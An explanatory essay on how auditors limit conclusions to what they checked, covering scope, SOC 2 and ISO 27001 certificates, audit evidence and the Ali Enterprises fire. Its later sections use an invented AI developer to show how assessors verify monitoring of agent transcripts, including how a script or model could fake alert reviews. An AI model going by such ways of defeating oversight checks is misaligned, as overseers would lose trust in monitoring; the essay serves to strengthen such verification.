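# How auditors and investigators limit their conclusions to what they could check

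## Claims of compliance and the scope of a check

A claim of compliance is an organisation's statement that its conduct meets stated criteria, which may be a law, a published standard, or a promise it made voluntarily. Companies make such claims about their accounts and computer security, states about their nuclear material, and AI companies about how they test and guard their most capable systems. Most people who rely on such a claim cannot check it themselves, so an outsider checks it for them. The outsider rarely sees everything; an auditor reads only some of the invoices, for example, and an inspector walks through only some of the buildings. What they can honestly conclude depends partly on how good the evidence is and partly on what the check is about, which is settled before anyone collects evidence.

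### Who takes part, and in what order

Accountants' international standard for checking claims about anything other than past financial results is ISAE 3000. National bodies republish it, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, whose *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) states that every such check has at least three parties: a "responsible party", a "practitioner" and the "intended users". *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, describes the users as typically the people who receive the responsible party's services, assets or information. In plainer words, the three parties are an organisation, an assessor and a reader. An assessor is anyone outside the organisation who checks the claim, whether an auditor, an inspector, an investigator or an evaluator.

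The organisation often has more than one role. It may have measured its own conduct before the assessor arrived, and it may also be the client who hires the assessor and agrees the terms. The reader usually takes no part in this and learns of it only through the written report. Some assessors come uninvited, under a court order or on the instruction of a legislature, and may find it harder to obtain evidence.

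Suppose a company claims that it closes the computer account of every departing employee within one working day. The criteria are the benchmark for testing that claim. They set the limit of one working day, the moment from which it is counted and the kind of account it covers. ISAE 3000 requires criteria firm enough for different assessors to reach reasonably consistent results, which excludes vague descriptions of expectations, such as a promise to close accounts "promptly". The evidence might be the personnel department's list of leavers and the log of closed accounts. A finding is what that evidence shows on one point, for example that the company closed 29 of 30 accounts on time and left one open for four days. The conclusion is the assessor's answer to the claim after weighing the findings, including those that count against it.

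The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires assessors to keep the conclusion clearly separate from the report's findings and recommendations. It also states that evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". A conclusion therefore always goes somewhat beyond the findings, and it can be wrong even when every finding is correct. The usual mistake is to draw a conclusion that covers more than the assessor checked.

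### The four dimensions of scope

The scope of a conclusion consists of the part of the organisation, the period, the criteria and the questions that the conclusion covers.

The claim about departing employees might concern the whole company, only its British staff, or everyone except contractors. ISAE 3000 allows an assessor to report on one part of a larger subject, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not concern the whole. The assessor should also consider what the organisation left out. In the standard's own example, a company asks for a report on its programmes with good environmental outcomes, and the assessor should consider whether the company is not reporting on more significant programmes with less favourable outcomes. A report on the good programmes could be entirely accurate and still mislead readers about the company.

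Conduct changes, so a conclusion about how a process worked ordinarily stops at the end of the period the assessor examined. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text states explicitly that the assessor gives no conclusion on whether the process will keep working. Someone who reads the report nine months later can only assume that it has.

Criteria are easy to overlook because people often use the word "compliant" without stating them. If a company's own rule allows one day to close an account but a customer's contract requires closure within an hour, closing the account after several hours complies with the rule and breaches the contract.

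An assessor can ask whether the company has a rule about leavers' accounts, whether the rule is well designed, whether staff follow it, or whether following it keeps former employees out of the network. A yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the next. Where a subject has several aspects, ISAE 3000 allows a separate conclusion on each, and the conclusions may differ in assurance, meaning how much confidence the assessor's work entitles readers to place in them.

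### Access, coverage and obstacles

Two other quantities, access and coverage, are often called scope. Access is what the assessor was able to see, test or ask. Coverage is the share of the relevant people, sites, records or systems that the assessor examined. Two audits can have the same scope, such as all departing employees in a company, but differ in access and coverage. An auditor who can open every personnel file but reads only one in ten has full access and low coverage. An auditor who reads every file provided, when a foreign subsidiary has withheld its own, has incomplete access but full coverage of the available files.

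A scope limitation is an obstacle that kept the assessor from evidence the conclusion needed. The term is slightly misleading, because the obstacle reduces the support for the conclusion without changing the scope. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text gives three sources of such obstacles: circumstances, as when an accident destroys the documents; the timing of the work, as when the process the assessor needed to watch took place before the assessor's appointment; and the organisation itself, which may obstruct the assessor. A blocked procedure is not a scope limitation if the assessor can get sufficient evidence another way, for example from a backup that holds the same dates as a lost account log. If the needed evidence is missing, there is a scope limitation even when the assessor has seen no sign of anything wrong.

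A scope agreed in advance therefore differs from a limit met during the work. Suppose the company and the auditor agree to look only at British staff. The auditor can examine them thoroughly and report without reservation, so long as the report says it covers only British staff. The report does not help a reader who cares about the German office, but it does not mislead that reader. Now suppose they agree to cover all staff, and the German office refuses to open its files. The claim still covers all staff, but the auditor lacks evidence for some of them. If no other evidence fills the gap, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

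This gives the organisation an incentive to have its awkward parts excluded early. ISAE 3000 has some defences against this. An assessor who can see beforehand that the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible must not accept the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it. Before accepting, the assessor considers why the client wants something excluded, and whether the client means to associate the assessor's name with the subject inappropriately. Once work has begun, the assessor must not agree to new terms without a reasonable justification, nor disregard evidence obtained before the change. Otherwise, a company could respond to every embarrassing request by narrowing the scope, then receive a clean report on what remained. These defences depend on the assessor's judgment, though, and an exclusion with a plausible business reason will often be accepted.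 The reader's only protection then is to read the scope paragraph carefully.

### How SOC 2 reports declare their scope

The most familiar example comes from computer security, where a company that stores or processes data for other firms can use one SOC 2 report to answer the same question from all its customers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations designed by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A control is an arrangement meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as the rule about leavers' accounts. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 examination generally concerns one or more systems that provide services, while the separate cybersecurity examination generally covers an entity's whole programme. The SOC 2 criteria come from a published list under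 five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

The report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls sound, and the auditor's opinion on both. Management's assertion is an attestation, a formal statement for which the organisation takes responsibility. The organisation is therefore the first to describe what the auditor will examine, but AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) supplies the benchmarks for judging that description.

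SOC 2 reports come in two types, which differ in the period they cover and in what the auditor assesses. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 1 report gives the auditor's view of the description and of the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. According to KirkpatrickPrice, an audit firm, a Type 1 report covers a single date.

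To check a rule on closing leavers' accounts, a Type 1 auditor on 30 June would read the rule, see that a resignation triggers a notice to the computing department, and judge whether that arrangement would close accounts in time if it worked. A Type 2 auditor for January to June would take people who left in those months and compare the dates they left with the dates their accounts closed. If the notices failed to arrive throughout March, the Type 1 report could still be entirely correct, but the Type 2 auditor would have a fair chance of noticing the failure. The Type 2 audit takes more work, since assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a point in time, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text also states.

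Suppliers complicate the first dimension, the part examined. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* lists hosting, application development, security monitoring and off-site backup among the jobs that companies commonly outsource, and notes that a company may be unable to meet the criteria without its supplier's controls. The company can present the supplier in two ways. The carve-out method leaves the supplier's services out of both the system description and the examination. The inclusive method covers both organisations in the description and extends the auditor's tests and opinion to the supplier's relevant controls.

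The inclusive method gives the reader more information but is rarer. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that the supplier has to agree to take part, open its staff and systems to another company's auditor, and share responsibility for the combined description. A large hosting company with thousands of customers and its own SOC reports has little reason to do that for one customer. The carve-out is therefore often a practical necessity, not a sign of bad faith. But a customer whose data sits on the hosting company's machines learns nothing from a carve-out report about the locks on the machine room, and has to ask for the hosting company's own report. This gap should not arise in the cybersecurity examination, because management there is responsible for all controls in its programme, whoever performs them, as the US Department of Labor notes.

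A scope statement also presupposes that somebody did the work it describes. In 2026 a whistleblower alleged that Delve, a compliance start-up, had generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes that Delve disputes aspects of this. The article also lists questions for anyone who receives a SOC 2 report. The first two, both about scope, are whether the report covers the systems the reader depends on or carves them out, and how old the examined period is.

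AI developers use these reports too. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, a page for customers of its ChatGPT services, says broadly, "Our products are covered in our SOC 2 Type 2 report". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix updated on 28 July 2026, is more specific. It shows which products are within the scope of SOC 2 Type 2 and of two international standards, with a tick for each, so a customer needs to check the row for the product it uses. The ticks cover security and privacy controls, not how OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities.

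### A certificate for one office

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body examines an organisation's management system and issues a certificate with a scope statement. The organisation chooses the scope to suit its needs, so, as the Cloud Security Alliance observes, scope statements always differ between organisations. For example, one certificate on the register of BSI, a British certification body, covers one floor of a London building and specified consultancy and systems work, and is valid from September 2024 to September 2027.

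Imagine a firm with offices in London, Leeds and Warsaw that holds an ISO 27001 certificate for London alone but advertises itself as "ISO 27001 certified". The certificate supports the claim that an outside body examined how the London office manages information security and found that it met the standard. The advertisement extends this claim to the whole firm, but the certificate provides no evidence about Leeds or Warsaw, which may even be better run than London. The wider claim is unsupported, but not necessarily false, and the certificate gives a customer whose work the Warsaw office handles no more reason for confidence.

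The firm might reply that all three offices follow the same policies, and sometimes this is a reasonable argument. Coalfire's *Key scoping factors when pursuing ISO 27001 cert* points out that a personnel department takes part in security through onboarding and awareness training. If the certifiers tested those activities, and the same department handles new staff in Leeds, their evidence is relevant to Leeds on that one point. It doesn't show who can enter the Leeds server room or whether anybody in Leeds follows the policies.

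Compliance firms treat overstating a certificate's scope as a common mistake. Coalfire describes sales staff as a known risk for unintentionally suggesting that the certificate covers the entire organisation, and CompliancePoint's *ISO 27001* calls the belief that certification applies to the whole company the biggest misconception about it. CompliancePoint adds that a firm cannot use the certificate to claim that its products are certified, an error about what was assessed as well as how much of the company was covered. Thoropass' *Your Vendor’s ISO 27001 Certificate Might Not Mean What You Think* sensibly recommends reading the scope statement and checking its legal entity, locations, products, services and processes against the service being bought.

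### AI developers, and an example with fifty deployments

People make the same mistake with artificial intelligence, though the part they examine is more often a piece of software than an office. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error, which means examining one component in isolation and treating the result as enough to judge the risk from the whole system or company.

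A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI developer is a company that trains models or significantly extends what existing models can do. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps with little human help. Its transcript records its instructions, messages, reasoning and actions during the task. A developer deploys a system when it makes the system available for real work, even if the only users are its own staff. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer, so these internal deployments matter to an assessor.

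A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with one by May 2025. The frameworks typically deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of control over AI systems. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. A developer could pass a compliance review by following a weak framework, so passing does not establish that its models are safe.

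The name of a check does not settle its scope either. Homewood and colleagues use "reviews" for checks against voluntary standards and associate "audits" with legal duties, more formal procedure and, typically, higher assurance. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for outside checks against both kinds of standard, provided that the assessor has deep access to non-public information. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have added a certification for AI systems and agents, which they present as a comprehensive review of business risk. The criteria for business risk are distinct from a developer's own safety promises.

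In an invented example, a developer claims that it monitors all 50 of its internal AI deployments, meaning that a person or a program reads the agents' transcripts and raises an alarm about forbidden conduct. Outside assessors checking the claim can access 40 of the deployments. They examine 20 of those, chosen at random, and find monitoring in place on all 20.

The scope is the developer's claim that monitoring, as the developer defines it, is in place on all 50 deployments at the time of the check. The assessors did not test whether the monitoring would catch anything, which is a separate question. They had access to 40 deployments and checked 20, so coverage is 40 per cent of the 50. The ten deployments they could not access are a scope limitation, unless they can find other sufficient evidence about them. If the developer and the assessors had agreed beforehand to check only the 40, there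 would be no scope limitation, but the conclusion would have to state that it applies to those 40.

The assessors can state without further argument that the developer monitors the 20 deployments they examined. The random draw also supports some statement about the other 20 within reach, because each had the same chance of selection as those examined, and the assessors can calculate how strong that statement can be. The draw by itself gives no basis for a statement about the ten deployments out of reach, since none of them could have been selected. The total of 50 is the developer's own count, so these figures would omit any deployment the developer left off its list.

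## What interviews, observation and documents can each establish

In the example of the 50 deployments, the assessors found monitoring in place on all 20 that they examined. They could have reached that finding in different ways. An engineer might have told them that monitoring was switched on, or they might have watched an analyst use it, read its log for the past month, or set off an alarm and waited to see whether anybody responded. Each method gives direct evidence of something narrower than "monitoring is in place", and the assessors would have to infer the rest.

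Financial auditors have the most developed rules on what each kind of evidence can establish. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). The American counterpart is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500 on 5 August 2026, but its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027, so auditors still use the existing text.

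Both standards distinguish the quantity of evidence from its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside the company alone, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above copies. It adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If ten managers say that a procedure works, and all of them rely on the same weekly summary, the auditor has roughly one piece of evidence, the summary itself.

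### Interviews

An interview shows directly what a person said on a particular day. An investigator has to infer that the person believes it, and needs a further inference to conclude that it is true. That conclusion is stronger when the person is describing their own work than when they are describing a colleague's.

Interviews are the best way to learn why people do things, what they do when the normal routine fails, and where the records are. A written policy on leavers' accounts is unlikely to mention that the computing department phones the personnel office on Fridays because the automatic notices are unreliable, but an employee may mention it. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), a guide from the American standards agency NIST, defines interviews to include discussions that lead the assessor to other evidence.

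People sometimes lie, but honest mistakes are probably more common. An employee asked what happens when somebody leaves may recite the rule without noticing that the usual practice is different. Others misremember, or know only their part of the process. The PCAOB therefore states that inquiry of company personnel, by itself, cannot support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. The FRC text has a similar rule, qualified by "ordinarily". The IAASB's *ISA 330*, the companion standard on responding to risk, requires auditors who test a control to combine inquiry with other procedures.

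The British text also notes that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, though it is ordinarily not enough to show that there is none. A single true exception disproves a claim that something always happens, so one interview can count for far more against such a claim than twenty can in its favour. When an employee says that the team stopped checking accounts in March, the statement is more credible because it goes against the employer's interest and perhaps the employee's own. The assessor still has to check it, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges.

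Assessors usually check what they hear in interviews against a record that someone made at the time, before anyone knew an assessor would ask. Under the 2018 edition of ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, auditors should accept as evidence only information that can be verified to some degree. An assessor who hears that accounts close within a day should therefore ask for the most recent case and look it up in the log.

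### Choosing and protecting the people interviewed

An organisation that picks the interviewees tends to pick people who know the rules and speak well of them. The assessor can avoid this by asking for a staff list or shift rota and choosing names from it. The NIST guide calls for a representative sample of people in key roles even at its most basic grade of interviewing, but under a footnote, the organisation tells assessors how many people to interview, what type and which individuals. That is reasonable for a government agency that wants to find the weaknesses in its own systems, but it would be a poor arrangement for an outsider whose report is meant to persuade the public.

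Prison inspectors need to hear from people who live under the control of those being inspected. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee (CPT) visits prisons, police stations and other places of detention in its member states. The 1987 European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, which created the committee, entitles its members to enter any such place, move around inside without restriction, interview detainees in private, and communicate freely with anyone they believe can supply relevant information. Free movement lets a delegation choose its witnesses by deciding which cell to open, instead of meeting whichever prisoners the governor brings to an office.

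An interview with a prisoner is private only if no guard can hear it. Employees are less exposed than prisoners, but they depend on their employer for pay and references, and a company lawyer in the room will affect what they volunteer. Even when the room is private, management usually knows who went into it, so if an assessor speaks to three people and the report contains an embarrassing detail, management has three suspects. Assessors can reduce this risk by speaking to more people than they need, including some with nothing sensitive to tell, and by leaving out details that identify the speaker. They can also get a written promise of no retaliation beforehand and contact the interviewees some weeks later to check whether the organisation kept it.

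The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a United Nations treaty on prison inspections, forbids any sanction against a person for giving inspectors information, "whether true or false". If it protected only true statements, the authorities could declare a statement false and punish the speaker, who would then have to prove from a cell that it was true. When a report protects witnesses by keeping them anonymous, readers cannot easily judge how reliable they are. The report can help by stating whether a witness saw the event or heard about it, where this does not identify the witness.

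The order of questions also matters. ISO 19011 suggests starting by asking people to describe their work, and advises care in choosing between open, closed and leading questions. "Do you close accounts within one working day?" reveals the right answer, whereas "Tell me about the last account you closed" does not, and the reply is likely to include a name, date or ticket number that the assessor can look up. The assessor can then fill the gaps with specific questions, because the interviewee can no longer fit the whole story to them.

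It also helps to ask people at different levels the same question, separately and close together in time. The head of security may describe the one-day rule for all leavers, while a helpdesk worker says that notices about contractors arrive once a week, and both may be sincere. The PCAOB requires an auditor who finds inconsistent evidence to do whatever further work is needed to resolve it, and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Agreement between levels is reassuring, but less so if everyone attended the same briefing.

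### Observation

Somebody who watches a procedure sees those people carry it out in that way, at that place and time, with an outsider present. This establishes that the staff can do it, but the observer has to infer that they normally do. Both accounting standards advise caution about that inference because the evidence is limited to the moment of observation and because being observed may affect how people behave.

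The standard example in auditing is stocktaking. An auditor who watches warehouse staff count boxes can see whether they follow the instructions and whether the boxes exist. According to the FRC text, inspecting a physical asset may provide reliable evidence that it exists, but not necessarily of who owns it or what it is worth. Similarly, an inspector who sees a fire extinguisher on a wall knows that it was there on the day of the visit, but would need to look at the gauge to know whether it was charged, and find other evidence to know whether it was there the week before.

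Observations also go out of date at different speeds. A staircase seen in June will almost certainly still be there in September. A door that was unlocked in June is much less certain to be unlocked in September, and a guard who was attentive is even less certain to be so. An assessor should therefore be more willing to generalise from the fixed parts of a building or computer system than from the conduct of the people in it.

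Since people usually behave better under observation, a failure in front of an assessor is stronger evidence of normal practice than a success. If staff skip a step while an assessor stands beside them, they probably skip it on other days as well. Unannounced visits reduce this effect, and so do long ones, because people find it hard to keep up their best behavior for weeks. Neither gives evidence about the months before the assessor came, so the assessor needs records for that period.

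### Documents

A policy shows directly what the organisation told its staff to do, and a record shows what a person or program entered. An assessor has to infer that staff followed the policy or that the recorded event took place. An assessor can go through a year of records in a few days, but could not watch a year of work.

The strength of an inference from a record depends on where the record came from. Under the FRC text, the reliability of internal documents depends on the controls over their production. The PCAOB requires auditors who use a company's own information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. For instance, a log that gives only dates cannot establish that the company met a one-hour deadline, even if the log is accurate. The PCAOB does not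 expect auditors to be experts at detecting forgeries. They must do extra work only when something suggests that a document may not be authentic, so an auditor who follows the standard can miss a forgery with no visible flaw.

Electronic records raise two practical problems. First, a company may have altered information from outside sources before giving it to the auditor, so the PCAOB requires the auditor to understand how the company received and handled the information, then to test either the information or the controls over it. Second, companies delete records. According to the British text, some electronic information may be irretrievable after a time, so the auditor may have to ask the company to keep it. An assessor who makes that request in the last week of a review may be too late.

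The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, warns that checking for a sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the review works. To establish that a manager reviewed the monthly figures and didn't just sign them, the auditor looks for the steps the manager took to identify unexpected differences and the results of investigating them. If a reviewer has raised no questions in three years, the work may be excellent, or the reviewer may be signing without reading.

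Assessors can make up for much of the weakness of an organisation's own records by checking them against a source it does not control. For example, a statement obtained directly from the bank is better evidence of a balance than the company's copy. If no outsider holds a record, assessors can interview the person who made the entry, without letting them consult the file, and check whether their description matches it.

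### Testing and reperformance

NIST defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. In reperformance, the assessor independently repeats a procedure or control that the organisation's staff carried out earlier. To test the rule on leavers' accounts, an assessor could try to log in with the credentials of someone who left last week. To reperform the company's monthly check, the assessor would recalculate the delays from the personnel list and the account log.

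A test shows how the system behaved with that input, in that configuration, on that day. Testing is often the strongest of the four methods because the assessor does not have to rely on an employee's word. The result can still mislead if the company has prepared a test environment that differs from the real one, or if staff know which request is the test. If engineers replaced the login system in April, a failed login today is also poor evidence about February, so the assessor needs change records to apply the result to earlier dates.

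If the assessor's figures match the company's, reperformance shows that the company's figures were right, but not that staff performed the check. Someone might have copied the figures from elsewhere or guessed that there were no late closures. An interview or the staff's working papers can help establish whether staff did the check. Tests also need permission when they could disrupt a live system, and asking for it may alert the people whose reaction the assessor wants to measure.

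### Grades of depth and coverage

After choosing a method, an assessor still has to decide how thoroughly to apply it. The NIST guide groups the methods as examine, interview and test, and grades each by coverage and by depth, meaning how rigorous and detailed the work is. The grades for interviews are as follows, and each includes the one before it.

| Grade | Depth | Coverage | What the work should allow the assessor to determine |
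|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | General, high-level questions | A representative sample of people in key roles | Whether the controls are in place and free of obvious errors |
| Focused | Adds in-depth questions where earlier answers indicate a need | Adds particular people who matter most to the objective | Also whether there are increased grounds for confidence that the controls work as intended |
| Comprehensive | Makes the in-depth questions more probing | A sufficiently large sample, plus those particular people | Also whether there are further grounds for confidence that they work consistently over time |

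The last column shows what statement each amount of work can support. A basic interview programme, for example, is not enough to conclude that a control works consistently. Depth is separate from coverage, so a ten-minute questionnaire for the whole department has broader coverage but less depth than a three-hour conversation with one engineer. Two competent assessors could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently large", because it is not a number. These wordings come from the 2014 edition of the guide, which NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) replaced. NIST's glossary still lists the three grades of coverage.

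NIST uses "examine" for both reading documents and watching activities, so if an assessor writes only "we examined the backup procedure", readers can't tell whether anyone saw a backup happen. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written to accompany an earlier edition, uses more specific verbs. An assessor can "review", "study" or "analyze" documents, in ascending order of rigour, and can "observe", "inspect" or "analyze" activities.

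The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026), adapted from a related NIST guide, includes an example that uses all three methods. The requirement is that only certain staff hold privileged accounts, which give wide control over a system. The assessor can examine the list of these accounts, interview the system administrators, and test the mechanisms that enforce the restriction. The Canadian guide also shows how a true finding can mislead. An assessor could correctly report that a site has a fence, even though the fence encloses only three-quarters of the site and leaves it open.

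### The Ali Enterprises factory

Ali Enterprises made clothes in a factory in Baldia Town, Karachi. In 2012 it sought certification to SA8000, a standard for working conditions developed by Social Accountability International. Social Accountability International leaves factory inspections to certification bodies, which a related organisation accredits. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, the Italian certification body RINA took the job but never visited the factory, because it subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a company with no accreditation of its own. RI&CA carried out its audits in June and July.

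Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, a summary of newspaper reporting, describes two inspectors who visited the factory to examine working conditions. The resulting certificate meant that the factory had met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety. Zaheer's *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012) says that SA8000 certification follows an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. RINA issued the certificate on 20 August 2012 (Social Accountability International, *Q & A*, 2012). On 11 September a fire in the building killed more than 250 people. Many could not escape because the windows had bars and only one exit was open. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but the arson does not explain why so many people could not get out.

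Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* says the audits failed to reveal that the factory was operating illegally, had no fire exits and had bars on all its windows. According to the campaign, Social Accountability International's own report on the fire found that the factory had denied the auditors access to parts of the site, and that they had not noticed that documents were falsified. If that account is right, document review failed because the papers were false, and observation failed because the auditors could not walk through every floor and try the doors. That check was the most likely to expose the false papers, and fire-drill records could not have replaced it.

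There is also some evidence that the factory staged what the auditors did see. The Clean Clothes Campaign published testimony from Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years. He said that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors came. He is one witness, and the organisation that published his testimony was campaigning against RINA. But an unannounced visit, or a private conversation with a few workers away from the building, could have tested in July whether the extinguishers were normally there.

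RINA instead maintained that the factory complied when audited, and that photographs taken after the fire appeared to show conditions substantially different from those about two months earlier. This defence is fair in principle, since an observation in July does not establish the state of a building in September. Managers can lock doors and remove extinguishers in an afternoon, and could fit bars to windows within two months. A change in the number of fire exits is harder to believe, unless somebody blocked them. RINA did not release its audit report, so outsiders cannot compare what the inspectors recorded with what the fire exposed. The defence also weakens the certificate, because if conditions could change so much in two months, buyers who read it on the day of issue had little reason to rely on inspections that were already weeks old.

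No later proceeding settled the dispute about the audit. In 2018 survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian office that handles grievances under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. OECD Watch records that they alleged RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, and that the case ended without a resolution. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) report in *The Human Price* that after the fire the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that the owners had been running a model business.

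### One claim checked by every method

Suppose the AI developer with the 50 deployments also claims that "every alert from our monitoring system is read by a person within a day." The assessors first agree with the developer that a day means 24 hours from when the system raises the alert, and that reading an alert means opening the agent's transcript and judging whether the agent did something forbidden. The assessors check the claim for June.

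They begin by choosing six analysts from the shift rota and speaking to each alone. All six describe the same routine, in which the shift on duty works through a queue and empties it before handing over. The interviews support the conclusion that six analysts, asked separately, described a routine under which staff would read every alert within a day. This is decent evidence that the routine exists and that staff know about it, but poor evidence of how often they miss an alert, because an analyst would not necessarily know.

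The assessors then obtain the log, which lists 3,000 alerts for June, each marked as read within 24 hours by an analyst's account. They can conclude only that, according to the developer's own record, someone or something using analysts' accounts marked all 3,000 listed alerts as read in time. A person could open an alert without reading it, and a short script could mark the whole queue every night, so the assessors should look at the pattern of times. If one account marked 180 alerts within a single minute on a Sunday, nobody read 180 transcripts in that minute, and the log would be evidence against the claim until someone explained the timing.

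On a Tuesday afternoon the assessors sit with the analysts for two hours. Nine alerts arrive, and for each one an analyst opens the transcript, reads it and writes a short note. This supports the statement that analysts read those nine alerts promptly while the assessors watched, but it gives little evidence about Sunday night. It also shows what a real reading looks like and roughly how long it takes, which makes the times in the log easier to judge.

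For the test, the assessors arrange with one senior engineer to have harmless agents set off ten alerts without warning the analysts. The assessors choose the times, which include nights and a weekend. Each transcript contains an odd detail, such as an invented file name. All ten alerts receive a note within 24 hours, and every note mentions the detail. The assessors can conclude that something processed the content of all ten alerts in time, but not yet that a person did. A script that only ticks boxes would have missed the file names, but a language model that drafts notes for analysts would have found them easily. To rule that out, the assessors have to go back and ask the analysts how they write their notes, and check which programs can write to the queue.

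Finally, the assessors draw 60 of the June alerts at random, read the transcripts themselves, and compare their judgments with the analysts' notes. They agree on 58. This reperformance supports the conclusion that the notes on those 60 alerts mostly match what a careful reader finds in the transcripts, and makes it less likely that the notes are mere formalities. It does not show when the analysts read the transcripts, so the assessors still depend on the log for that. How far the result applies to the other 2,940 alerts depends on what the sample can support.

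The three methods together support stronger conclusions than any one alone, because they are prone to different errors. The FRC text makes the same point about consistent evidence from different sources or of a different nature. A developer that invented its log would have had to make it agree with ten alerts whose times the assessors had recorded themselves, and with nine they had watched. But the analysts, the log and the transcripts all come from the developer, so the evidence is less independent than the number of methods suggests.

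If the analysts' answers and the system's permissions rule out automatic notes, the assessors could write that in June the developer had a working routine for people to read alerts within 24 hours. They could add that the log records such a reading for all 3,000 listed alerts, and that their interviews, observation, tests and rereading found nothing to contradict the log. A claim about every alert would still depend on the log. All ten test alerts appeared in it, which is some evidence that alerts reach it, but if the system dropped another kind of alert before logging it, none of this work would have detected that.

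## When the organisation supplies the evidence about itself

The assessors who checked the June alerts chose their own analysts, times and samples, but the developer still supplied the staff, the log and the transcripts. Many assessors have less independence than that, and some statements in their reports rest only on the organisation's word. These statements can be useful and even necessary, as long as readers can tell which ones they are.

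### Four grades of support

Each statement in an assessor's report has one of four grades of support, and the grade determines which verb the assessor can use. The examples below again use the developer with 50 deployments.

| Grade | What supports the statement | Verb | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by the assessor | The assessor examined or tested the matter | find | "We found monitoring in place on the 20 deployments we examined." |
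| Corroborated by an independent source | The organisation says so, and a source that does not depend on it agrees | corroborate | "The developer states that it bought monitoring software for all 50 deployments, and the seller's records corroborate this." |
| Attested by the organisation | The organisation says so and takes responsibility for it | state | "The developer states that monitoring is in place on the ten deployments we could not access." |
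| Assumed | Nobody has shown it, and the assessor takes it as true in order to proceed | assume | "We assume that no deployment is missing from the developer's list." |

The grade describes where the support for a statement comes from, not how likely the statement is to be true. A company is probably right about the size of its own staff, while an assessor who watches an unfamiliar procedure for an hour may misunderstand it. The grade matters most to readers who don't trust the organisation, because they can discount what it attested and keep what the assessor found.

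A report misleads when it presents a statement as better verified than it was. Suppose the assessors write that "monitoring is in place on all 50 deployments" when they have only the developer's word for ten of them. The statement may well be true, but readers will think that somebody checked all 50. Usually nobody intends this. The body of the report includes the words "the developer states", someone cuts them from the summary to save space, and a newspaper quotes the summary.

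The verb "confirm" is especially likely to mislead. "The company confirmed that the logs are complete" means only that the company said so, but many readers will think somebody checked. A manager's own slide deck does not corroborate what she said in an interview. An assumption can also end up as a fact in the final draft if an assessor writes it down at the start and the organisation doesn't object.

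### Written representations in a financial audit

Financial auditors have a formal procedure for accepting an organisation's statements about itself. Near the end of an audit, management signs a letter of written representations, which confirm certain matters or support other evidence. The rules are in the international standard ISA 580, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018).

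Management must state in the letter that it has met its responsibility for preparing the accounts, that the accounts reflect every transaction, and that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on. The auditor can test the documents management provides but cannot tell from them whether management has provided everything. Under the Irish text, the auditor must therefore ask management for confirmation, and receive it, before concluding that the information was complete.

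Intentions raise a similar problem. The value of a building in the accounts may depend on whether the company means to sell it, and only management knows that. The auditor can still test the stated intention, for instance by checking whether the company carried out its earlier plans and is able to carry out this one.

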